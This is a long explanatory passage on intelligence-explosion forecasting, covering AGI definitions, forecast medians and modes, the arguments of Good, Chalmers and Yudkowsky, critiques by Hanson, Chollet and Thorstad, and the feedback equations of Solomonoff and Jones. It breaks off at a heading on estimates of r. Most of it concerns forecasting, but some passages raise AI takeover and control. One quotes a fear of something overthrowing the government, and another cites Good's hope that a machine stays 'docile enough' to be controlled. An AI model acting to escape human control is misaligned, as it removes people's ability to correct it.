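# Forecasts of an Intelligence Explosion and the Timelines of Organisations Pursuing Artificial General Intelligence

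## What is being forecast

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical, very rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) that would follow once AI systems did much of the work of improving AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good described one in 1965, and people have forecast dates for it, or for the milestones leading up to it, ever since. Some organisations have planned their work around those dates. In the field, a "timeline" is a forecast of when a named AI milestone will arrive. Timelines are easy to misread, partly because forecasters use the same terms for quite different milestones and because headlines usually reduce a wide range of possible dates to a single year.

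### The basic terms

The most common milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel.

People still disagree about what would count as AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects rival definitions. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could be used in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it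 developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests for this with batteries adapted from human intelligence tests, covering ten equally weighted abilities such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper states that it is measuring human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. A system could score 100% and still lack the specialist know-how that most well-paid work needs, so it might meet this definition but not OpenAI's.

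Superintelligence is a higher threshold. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Recursive self-improvement is the process that is supposed to lead from one to the other. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how it would work at one company. If the company can hand a large share of its coding and experiments to its AI, the next model arrives sooner. That model does more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. The process has no single starting moment. Mowshowitz (2026) accepts this in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but thinks it is still useful to speak of a point where the process has clearly begun in earnest, with people increasingly out of the loop.

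An "intelligence explosion" happens if AI self-improvement keeps going instead of fizzling out, as it could if each gain made the next one harder to find. Some authors reserve the term for growth that would, in theory, reach infinity in finite time. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* sorts explosions by what AI has to improve. A software explosion needs only better software. An "AI-technology" explosion also needs better chip designs, and a "full-stack" explosion needs both of these and better chip production. The difference matters for forecast dates because training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory.

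Takeoff is the stretch between roughly human-level AI and far more capable AI. Its length is a separate forecast from its start, and somebody can quite consistently expect a late start and a quick takeoff. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) draws the line at AI that outdoes human AI researchers: the time up to that point is a matter of timelines, and the time from there to superintelligence is takeoff. (METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do.)

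### Three meanings of "singularity"

Older forecasts and many recent ones refer to a technological singularity, a point at which technological change becomes too fast to foresee or control. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that people were using the word to conflate three separate ideas, and he gave each idea a core claim and a bolder strong claim.

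One is accelerating change, which he associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. On this view, new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. The strong version holds that the acceleration follows smooth curves, usually exponentials, and that you can use them to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

Another sense of "singularity" is the event horizon, which comes from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge. In Vinge's view, technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the world after that will differ in kind from ours. In the strong version, the future past that point is absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being that smart, just as nobody can predict a chess computer's moves without playing at its level.

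The last is the intelligence explosion, which both Good and Yudkowsky describe. Minds smarter than ours would be better at making smarter minds. In the strong version, each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process produces superintelligence.

Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support each other but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might predict what 2099 will be like by extending today's curve for computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That prediction contradicts both the event horizon claim, that nobody could know what happens after that point, and the intelligence explosion claim, that progress would become much faster than the old curve.

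For someone reading a dated forecast, the upshot is that only strong accelerating change comes with a method for finding the date. An explosion is a claim about the shape of events once they get going and could begin in any decade. The event horizon rules out forecasts of what lies beyond it, though not of when we get there. (Vinge himself offered a range of years.)

### Same year, different event

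Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (November 2026) quoted three alarmed people. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said it seemed the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of somebody or something overthrowing the government. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. These are different kinds of claims. Kokotajlo was dating a change in the pace of AI research. Christiano was describing a harm he saw a reasonable chance of, which is a good deal less than expecting it. Cotra was reporting what one line of evidence would imply if taken at face value.

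Forecasters who want to be precise use narrower milestones than AGI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines the automated coder as AI so good that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Such an AI might still be poor at deciding which experiments are worth running. The superhuman AI researcher has to be good at that too. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A more advanced milestone is "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

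The word "could" matters because visible economic change has to wait until firms buy the systems and rearrange their work around them, and forecasters disagree enormously about how long that takes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked and revised, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date in that survey was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. According to the report, changing how the question is framed can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

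One person can also give different dates for different capabilities. *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying in 2023 that a model that passes for a well-educated human in an hour's conversation might be two or three years away. It also quotes him as predicting a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. The difference in dates doesn't necessarily mean he changed his mind, because the second prediction requires much more capable AI.

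The forecasts also depend on conditions, which people tend to leave out when they repeat the forecasts. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) assumes no large-scale catastrophe, no slowdown by governments or companies, and no serious disruption of supply chains. The August 2026 forecasts by Lifland and colleagues assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. These forecasts estimate how soon the milestone could come if nothing delays it. A person who thinks a pause is fairly likely can accept every technical judgement behind them and still forecast a later year.

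Real disagreements remain, and Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Epoch AI points out in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* that a person can have long timelines without expecting AI to do badly on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). That person may think that benchmark scores reveal little about the distance to human-level AI. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, an author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades.

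### Medians, modes and long tails

A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution over the possible dates. In August 2026 Lifland put a 10% chance on an automated coder by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. The 50% date is the median, by which he thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It is about two and a half years after his 10% date and more than forty years before his 90% date.

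Most timelines are lopsided, with a long tail of later dates, because the event can't come earlier than today but can come very late or never. The AI Futures Project gives another reason for the tail. It expects growth in computing power and the research workforce to slow over time, so if a milestone isn't reached in the next few years, the remaining probability is spread over many later ones.

When a forecast has a long tail, three quantities that people loosely call "the predicted date" differ. For simplicity, suppose a forecaster allows only six possible years.

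| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 25% |
| 2029 | 15% | 40% |
| 2031 | 15% | 55% |
| 2036 | 15% | 70% |
| 2045 | 15% | 85% |
| 2080 | 15% | 100% |

Her mode, the single most likely year, is 2028, though she thinks there is a 75% chance that it is wrong. Her median is 2031, the year when the running total of her probabilities passes 50%. Her mean, the average of the years weighted by their probabilities, is 2040. If she moved the last entry from 2080 to 2180, the mean would rise to 2055, but the mode and median would not change. If she changed it to "never", she would have no mean. This is why forecasters usually quote medians.

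Around the start of 2026, several newspapers overstated how much the AI Futures Project had changed its forecasts. They compared the year in its AI 2027 scenario with the output of its new model at median settings. The scenario's year was closer to a mode, and the forecasters' medians were mostly later, though Lifland conceded in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

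Medians can also shift when forecasters have learned little. Suppose 2028 passes without the milestone being reached. The invented forecaster removes that row and scales up the rest, so each remaining year gets 20% and her median becomes 2036. The jump is this large only because her table has so few rows. Alternatively, suppose her original table assumed no slowdown, and she now gives a one-in-five chance to a pause that would delay the milestone until after 2045. Her chance of arrival by 2031 drops from 55% to 44%, and her median again becomes 2036, though her view of the technology has not changed.

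### Why one outcome settles so little

If 2028 passes without the event, a forecaster who gave it a 25% chance was hardly wrong, since she gave that result 75%. A rival who gave the event only 5% does slightly better, because he gave the result 95%, but a ratio of 95 to 75 is weak evidence that he is the better forecaster. If the same thing happened on ten unrelated questions, the ratio would grow to about eleven to one. Scoring forecasters therefore mostly requires a set of forecasts rather than a single one. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and averages the squares over all the questions. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question gives 0.25.

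Forecasting questions about AI are usually related. One surprisingly good model can raise ten benchmark scores at once, so ten correct forecasts about those scores are much weaker evidence of forecasting skill than ten on unrelated questions.

A single result does count against a forecast if the forecaster had nearly ruled it out. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues reported that even the most aggressive of their August distributions had assigned a probability of less than 4% to the speed-up of AI progress that they now inferred from a METR report. They were right to look for faults in their model, although the speed-up was itself an estimate with a wide range.

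### What people base the dates on

Some of the case for an early date rests on argument alone, starting with Good's. Such arguments can make an explosion plausible, but they don't provide a date. Mathematical models of the feedback loop specify the conditions under which progress would speed up or die away. To get a year, forecasters mostly extrapolate a trend, for instance in computing power or in the length of task that AI can complete, and they need to choose a threshold that counts as arrival. Scenario models combine several trends with a feedback loop, and their results can be sensitive to their settings. METR found that one disputed setting in the AI Futures Project's model could shift the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

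Surveys and prediction platforms collect people's judgements, which may rest on any of the above. The plans of AI organisations show what insiders believed strongly enough to act on. Old predictions show how accurate such beliefs have been, though Sarma and colleagues warn that the field has few resolved forecasts for judging anyone's accuracy. The newest kind of evidence is direct measurement of how much AI already speeds up AI research. It is the most relevant to an intelligence explosion, but it does not show how long the speed-up will last, and the companies hold most of the data.

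## The argument that self-improving machines would cause an explosion

### Good's argument

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes Alan Turing as predicting in 1951 that once machines began to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, later explained how machines could overtake people so quickly.

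In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good imagined a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would in turn design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

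Much of this follows from the definition, because a machine that beats everybody at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines. We still need evidence that people can build such a machine, and that each machine would design a successor enough better than itself to keep the process going. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but gave little support for the claim that the improvement would continue.

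B. V. Bowden, a British scientist, said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since human brains are easier to make by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. His earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), put the extra cost even lower. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more, but going from there to "the baby Newton and better" would add only a small percentage. He gave no calculation for either figure, and both rest on a hunch that the gap between ordinary and extraordinary human minds is small compared with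 the distance a machine has to cover to reach either.

In 1962, Good gave the date as 1978, "for what it is worth". In 1965, among conclusions that he described as primarily his own opinions, he wrote that people would more probably than not build such a machine within the twentieth century. He did not derive either date from his argument about design. He used the number of neurons in the brain to estimate what the machine would cost, but did not explain how he chose the year. He also thought it possible but unlikely that machines would reach a limit and remain merely "fantastically useful". His guess about the method has proved more accurate than his dates. He expected a very large artificial neural network that learned partly by reward and punishment and had a high ability with language.

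### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument as a list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where it goes wrong. Chalmers is a philosopher of mind, and he uses "AI" in a demanding sense, for a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

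1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Every line of the argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a successful ban on the research.

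Chalmers calls the opening claim the equivalence premise and gives two arguments for it. The first is that the brain is a machine, that we will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would count as AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it faster. A critic could object that the brain does something no artificial system can copy, or that evolution was extraordinarily lucky. Chalmers finds neither objection very plausible, but he concedes that the long history of overoptimistic predictions about AI should make people more cautious.

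The extension premise, the step from AI to AI+, depends on whether the method used to reach AI is easy to extend. If a learning algorithm produces a human-level system, a better algorithm or more training will probably produce a more intelligent one. But human reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, and doing it better does not produce geniuses. Similarly, simulating a brain more accurately only reproduces that brain. Chalmers answers that even a method that can't be extended would help to find one that can, since simulated brains could run on fast hardware and do research.

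Good's reasoning appears in the last step, which Chalmers calls the amplification premise. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its designer and correspondingly better at design, it can build a machine 10% more intelligent than itself, and that machine can do the same. At that rate, intelligence reaches 100 times its starting level after 49 generations.

That reasoning depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument. In his example, the gains in intelligence are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, halving each time. Every machine is more intelligent than the one that designed it, but intelligence levels off at about 21% above where it began. The popular version of the argument usually stops at the claim that smarter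 machines can build smarter machines, which doesn't establish that there would be an explosion, because it is also true when the gains shrink in this way.

Chalmers defends proportionality by arguing that small differences in human ability seem to produce large differences in what people design. His example is Turing, who gave us the computer when an average person would not have. He adds that even if the gains in intelligence shrink, a modest gain combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion. The point about speed seems right. The Turing example is weaker, because Turing built on decades of other people's logic and engineering, and it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to his own ability.

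Whether proportionality holds also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. A series that grows by a constant 10% on one scale grows by a shrinking percentage on a logarithmic version of it. Chalmers deals with this partly by insisting on a scale that fits our intuitions and partly by showing that the argument can do without "intelligence". It requires only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link from that ability to others that people care about, such as doing science. He thinks the link is an open question, since a machine could in principle become extremely good at programming without becoming much good at making peace.

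Chalmers had stated the proportionality thesis clearly, but few of his critics addressed it. He replied to 26 commentaries in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) and was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the thesis.

### Returns on thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) centres on the same assumption, that an AI can use its thinking to improve its own hardware and software, which gives it more or better thinking to put into further improvements. Yudkowsky calls this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment. He asked how large it would be and wanted economists and others to work out what shape it would take.

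He goes back to the nuclear chain reaction, this time with the figures for the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. The number to watch was k, the average number of neutrons that one neutron gives rise to by splitting atoms. If k is below 1, a burst of neutrons dies out. If it is above 1, the number grows exponentially. In Fermi's pile k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. Had the immediate neutrons alone given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. (He says explicitly that he is not arguing from the analogy, since uranium atoms aren't intelligent.)

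Yudkowsky then describes three possible values of k for AI. In the "fizzle" case, each further gain takes exponentially more effort than the one before, so work w returns only log(w). In base ten, a million units of work return 6 units, and reinvesting those 6 raises the return to about 6.000003. Millions of artificial geniuses would then get only a little more done than one, and life would go on much as before. In the "combustion" case, k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, and AI speeds up growth without a sudden break. An explosion requires k to be well above 1 on a short timescale, which could happen if an AI can improve itself by rewriting software or acquiring existing computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

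His evidence for the explosive case comes from human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If better minds were exponentially harder to find, the later stage should have been much slower. Natural selection kept finding improvements at a decent rate without getting any better at searching, so a process that got better at searching with every improvement ought to speed up.

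Yudkowsky calls the short version "incredibly oversimplified". In a note introducing the paper, he reads the growth of the human brain as a sign that extra brain was bringing increasing gains in survival and offspring, presumably because the wiring was improving. He warns against treating it as a direct measure of how intelligence grows with brain size. The paper gives a section to each of two further gaps in the evidence. What was easy for natural selection may not be easy for engineers. And only a species whose ancestors became cleverer can look back at the record, so we would see a successful run even if such runs were very rare. I think the record is real evidence against the fizzle, at least for the part of the range that evolution explored, but much weaker evidence about minds well beyond ours.

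### Hanson: many pieces, many owners

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, or "foom", and they debated it again in person in 2011. Hanson thinks ability comes mostly from many accumulated pieces of knowledge and technique rather than from a single trick. He expects no project to have more than a small share of these pieces, so no single system should be able to get far ahead of the rest of the world.

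Yudkowsky attributes roughly the combustion case to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed this as a fair summary. On this view, a single AI is small compared with an economy of seven billion people. AI progress would depend for a long time on contributions from everywhere, and one machine's work on itself would add very little. Even so, Hanson has predicted much faster growth than today's, with an economy run on simulated human brains doubling in size every month to every year.

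In Chalmers's terms, Hanson is attacking the support for the amplification premise. In the proof, each machine designs its successor. If the whole economy produces the successor instead, a machine that is 10% more intelligent improves only one input among thousands, and there's no reason to expect a 10% better result. Extremely capable AI might still arrive, but in many places and over a longer period.

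Yudkowsky replies that the economy is a misleading guide. People have used the gains from farming, science and computing to improve almost everything except their own brains, which they could not enlarge, speed up or rewire. An AI could do all three to itself, so its growth should be much faster than ours has been. This is a good reason to doubt that AI would keep to the old growth rate, but a weaker reason to expect one AI to leave the others behind, because a rival system could improve itself in the same ways. Somebody could therefore agree with Yudkowsky about the speed and with Hanson about the number of winners.

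### Chollet: science already improves itself

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for designing tests of machine reasoning, made a different objection in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that what a mind can do depends on its body, its surroundings and above all the culture it grows up in, rather than on a quantity of intelligence stored in its brain. In his view, culture holds most of what we think of as human ability, and a better brain in the same surroundings would soon be limited by them.

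This objection challenges an assumption behind all of Chalmers's premises, that we can compare how much intelligence different systems have. Chalmers's version without "intelligence" avoids part of the objection, because we don't need a universal measure to say that one system is better than another at AI research as people now do it, in the surroundings where they do it. But Chollet can apply the same objection to the research itself. If progress depends on experiments, equipment and other people's results, then these limit how far a cleverer researcher can get.

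His other argument is against proportionality. Science is already a self-improving system, because it produces instruments, statistical methods and computers that scientists use to do more science. By Good's reasoning it should have exploded, but it has advanced at a fairly steady pace even though the number of people and the amount of money going into it have grown enormously.

The obvious answer is that scientists' brains stayed the same through all of that growth, which is the point Yudkowsky makes about the economy. Whether this answer works depends on what has limited science. Machines that supply more and better minds would speed science up greatly if the limit was the number and quality of minds, but they would help less if it was mostly the time that experiments take. It is hard to tell from the history of science which is true, because nobody has ever been able to vary the scientists'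 minds.

### Thorstad: improvements get harder

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving systems would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that it rests on "scientifically implausible growth assumptions" and that the philosophical defences by Chalmers and by Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), do not rescue it. The claim requires rapid growth sustained over a long period, which he sees several reasons to doubt.

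One objection is that ideas get harder to find. In most fields the easy discoveries come early, and keeping up the same pace takes more and more researchers. This is some historical evidence for the diminishing returns in Chalmers's series of 10%, 5% and 2.5%. The reply is that an explosion would also bring more and better researchers, so the outcome depends on whether research effort rises faster than difficulty. Thorstad is right that nobody can assume it will, but rising difficulty doesn't guarantee that it won't. Settling the question takes equations for diminishing returns and data to put into them.

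Bottlenecks can limit progress even if ideas stay easy to find. Suppose half the time it takes to develop a better model is spent on work that AI can speed up, and the other half on waiting for experiments to finish. Even an infinitely fast AI researcher would then only halve the total time. To do better, an AI would have to find ways of learning as much from fewer or smaller experiments. Perhaps it could, but that is a further claim that isn't part of Good's argument.

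Thorstad also finds little sign that intelligence has grown exponentially, although computing power has done so for decades. If each fixed step in performance requires multiplying the computing power again, that looks like the logarithmic return in Yudkowsky's fizzle. But this comparison also depends on the units, and there is no agreed scale for saying that one AI system is twice as intelligent as another. A fixed step on a test can make a small or a huge difference to what a system is useful for. Thorstad's argument still shifts the burden of proof to those who claim exponential growth in intelligence, who should be able to say on what scale they measure it.

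All of these objections apply to the amplification premise. A person can accept them and still expect human-level AI, and even AI somewhat more capable than the best humans, quite soon.

### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a preprint dated 30 November 2025, argues from the historical record instead. El Louadi writes that sixty years after Good's paper, there are "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. In experiments, self-improvement has brought modest gains for a cycle or two before levelling off, and humans came up with every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025.

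Later work supports him on self-improvement experiments. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) reviewed systems that revise their own answers, prompts, memory or code. Most of the gains quickly ran out. Without outside feedback, models often failed to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Even more sophisticated systems relied on tests that people had written. They found no deployed system that had convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

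So there is no good evidence that current models can set off an explosion unaided, but this does not refute Good. The amplification premise begins "if there is AI+", and no machine had surpassed the best human AI designers in the years El Louadi covers. Good was wrong about the date. Zhang and colleagues also recall John von Neumann's idea from the late 1940s that machines below some critical level of complexity can only build simpler machines, while machines above it could build ever more complex ones. If self-improvement has a similar threshold, failures below it are weak evidence about what happens above it. But this defence also makes the premise nearly impossible to test until the machine exists, so believers can't claim the record as support either.

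El Louadi's two charts are less persuasive than the experiments. One shows AI performance improving along a smooth line with no sudden acceleration. But he calculated the line by putting the growth in computing power into a known formula for how performance depends on it, so the line was bound to be smooth. The other shows research spending rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit, regardless of how fast their abilities are improving.

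His evidence also stops in November 2025. Later measurements, including METR's study of Anthropic, bear directly on the claim that nothing of the kind has begun, but they concern a looser process than the one Zhang and colleagues were looking for. A company whose staff and AI systems build the next model together could speed up a great deal even if none of its models improved itself unaided.

### Why no date follows

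Even if every premise is true and the proportionality thesis holds, the argument doesn't establish how long a generation lasts. Forty-nine generations of 10% gains give a 100-fold increase, which takes about four years if each generation lasts a month and nearly five centuries if each lasts ten years. Similarly, with k fixed at 1.0006, the doubling time in Fermi's pile could be two minutes or a tenth of a second, depending on the delays.

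Chalmers defines his time words very loosely, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. He chose these figures to be cautious, and choosing others would not change the premises. Yudkowsky gives the date of an intelligence explosion as an example of something we would like to know but probably can't.

One version of the argument, set out in 1985 by the early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, does seem to give a timescale. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and human-level AIs running on those computers take over the job of designing them. The next doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the following doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings fitting into four years. Physical limits would stop the process before speeds became infinite. But even if it worked perfectly,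 the four years would begin only when AI reached human level, so a forecaster still needs a separate estimate of that date.

People who take Good's argument seriously have predicted very different dates. Vinge wrote in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see even human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it somewhat more likely than not before 2100. He put little trust in forecasts based on hardware trends because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right software, which no one had come close to doing.

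## Mathematical models of the feedback loop

Chalmers's two series, one with steady gains of 10% and the other with gains that halve each time, differ only in how hard the next improvement is. Since 1985 people have put that difference into equations. The equations show which conditions would produce an explosion and which numbers a forecaster would need, though most of those numbers are still poorly known.

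### Solomonoff's equations

The version of Solomonoff's argument given above, with infinitely many doublings in four years, leaves out money and human scientists. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, included both. He wrote c for the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, and x for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending on artificial scientists. At R = 1 and starting prices, a year's spending buys as much capacity as the whole human community has. The model has two equations:

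dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

The first equation means that the community grows by the money spent times what each dollar buys. The second means that the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of scientists working on it. Solomonoff set the constant A so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. Once there are as many artificial scientists as human ones, the cost halves every two years.

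Together the equations give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because of the squared term, doubling a large community roughly quadruples its growth rate, and c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff put that time at 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so cutting spending by a factor of 100 delays the infinity by only about 17 years. Solving the equation again gives times about a tenth of a year shorter.

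To estimate dates, he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer scientists of the day, would then have cost $100 billion, but falling prices would reduce that to $100 million by 2025. If somebody spent $10 million a year from then on, the model would reach infinity about 11 years later. This calculation covers only the hardware. The software first needed a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could be anywhere from 1 to 50 years away.

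Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid, and instead of infinite growth he projected that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper, which until then had required radically new technologies such as the transistor. In his second equation, a year of one scientist's work produces the same percentage improvement however far the field has come, so there are no diminishing returns.

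### The standard model

Most recent papers start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which does allow for diminishing returns:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, so when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much. L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the work done, because they duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which was Thorstad's objection.

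As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out what changes when AI does all of it. The amount of labour is then the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L rises in proportion to A. If computing power stays fixed, A improves at a rate proportional to A^(1+λ−β), and its percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). That growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β. Most authors write r for λ/β, so progress accelerates only if r exceeds 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, so nobody should compare his values with the ones below.)

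The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. At r = 1, twice the research gives twice the efficiency. To double efficiency once more, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so the work needed for each doubling grows by the same factor. But each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce, so the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before. This calculation assumes that λ is 1.

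Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a toy example. One artificial researcher writes a paper a month, and it takes two papers to double efficiency, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If every doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the first three need 2, 6 and 18 papers and take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If every doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many doublings would take 8 months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress still accelerates if the work needed for a doubling grows by less than a factor of two each time the workforce doubles.

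The table shows what follows if the first doubling after full automation takes two months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until software is about 1,000 times better | Limit of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 107 months | none |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 49 months | none |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 20 months | none |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 13 months | 18 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 10 months | 11 months |
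| 2.4 | 0.67 | 6 months | 6 months |

At r = 1.2, the doublings take 2 months, 1.78 months, 1.59 months and so on, each about 0.89 times as long as the one before. The sum of this series is its first term divided by one minus that factor, 2 ÷ (1 − 0.89), or about 18 months. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last, so the total time grows without limit.

Progress can be fast even while it is slowing. Forethought works through a case in which r is 0.7, so each doubling of software takes longer than the last, and the first doubling takes one month. Starting from systems that can already do all AI research, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

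The length of the first doubling matters as much as r, because every time in the table scales with it. With a first doubling of six months, the limit at r = 1.2 moves from 18 months to about four and a half years. Six months is Forethought's estimate of the current pace, between estimates of about eight months for the efficiency of training language models and about four months for the cost of running them. Eth and Davidson give "a doubling time of a month or two" as a ballpark figure for the pace after full automation.

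They expect the jump because the workforce would suddenly be so large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates its size. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate around 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI models used about half a million tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, and the paper allows for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate also assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than current models. Forethought warns that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation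 to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, even 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

### Estimates of r

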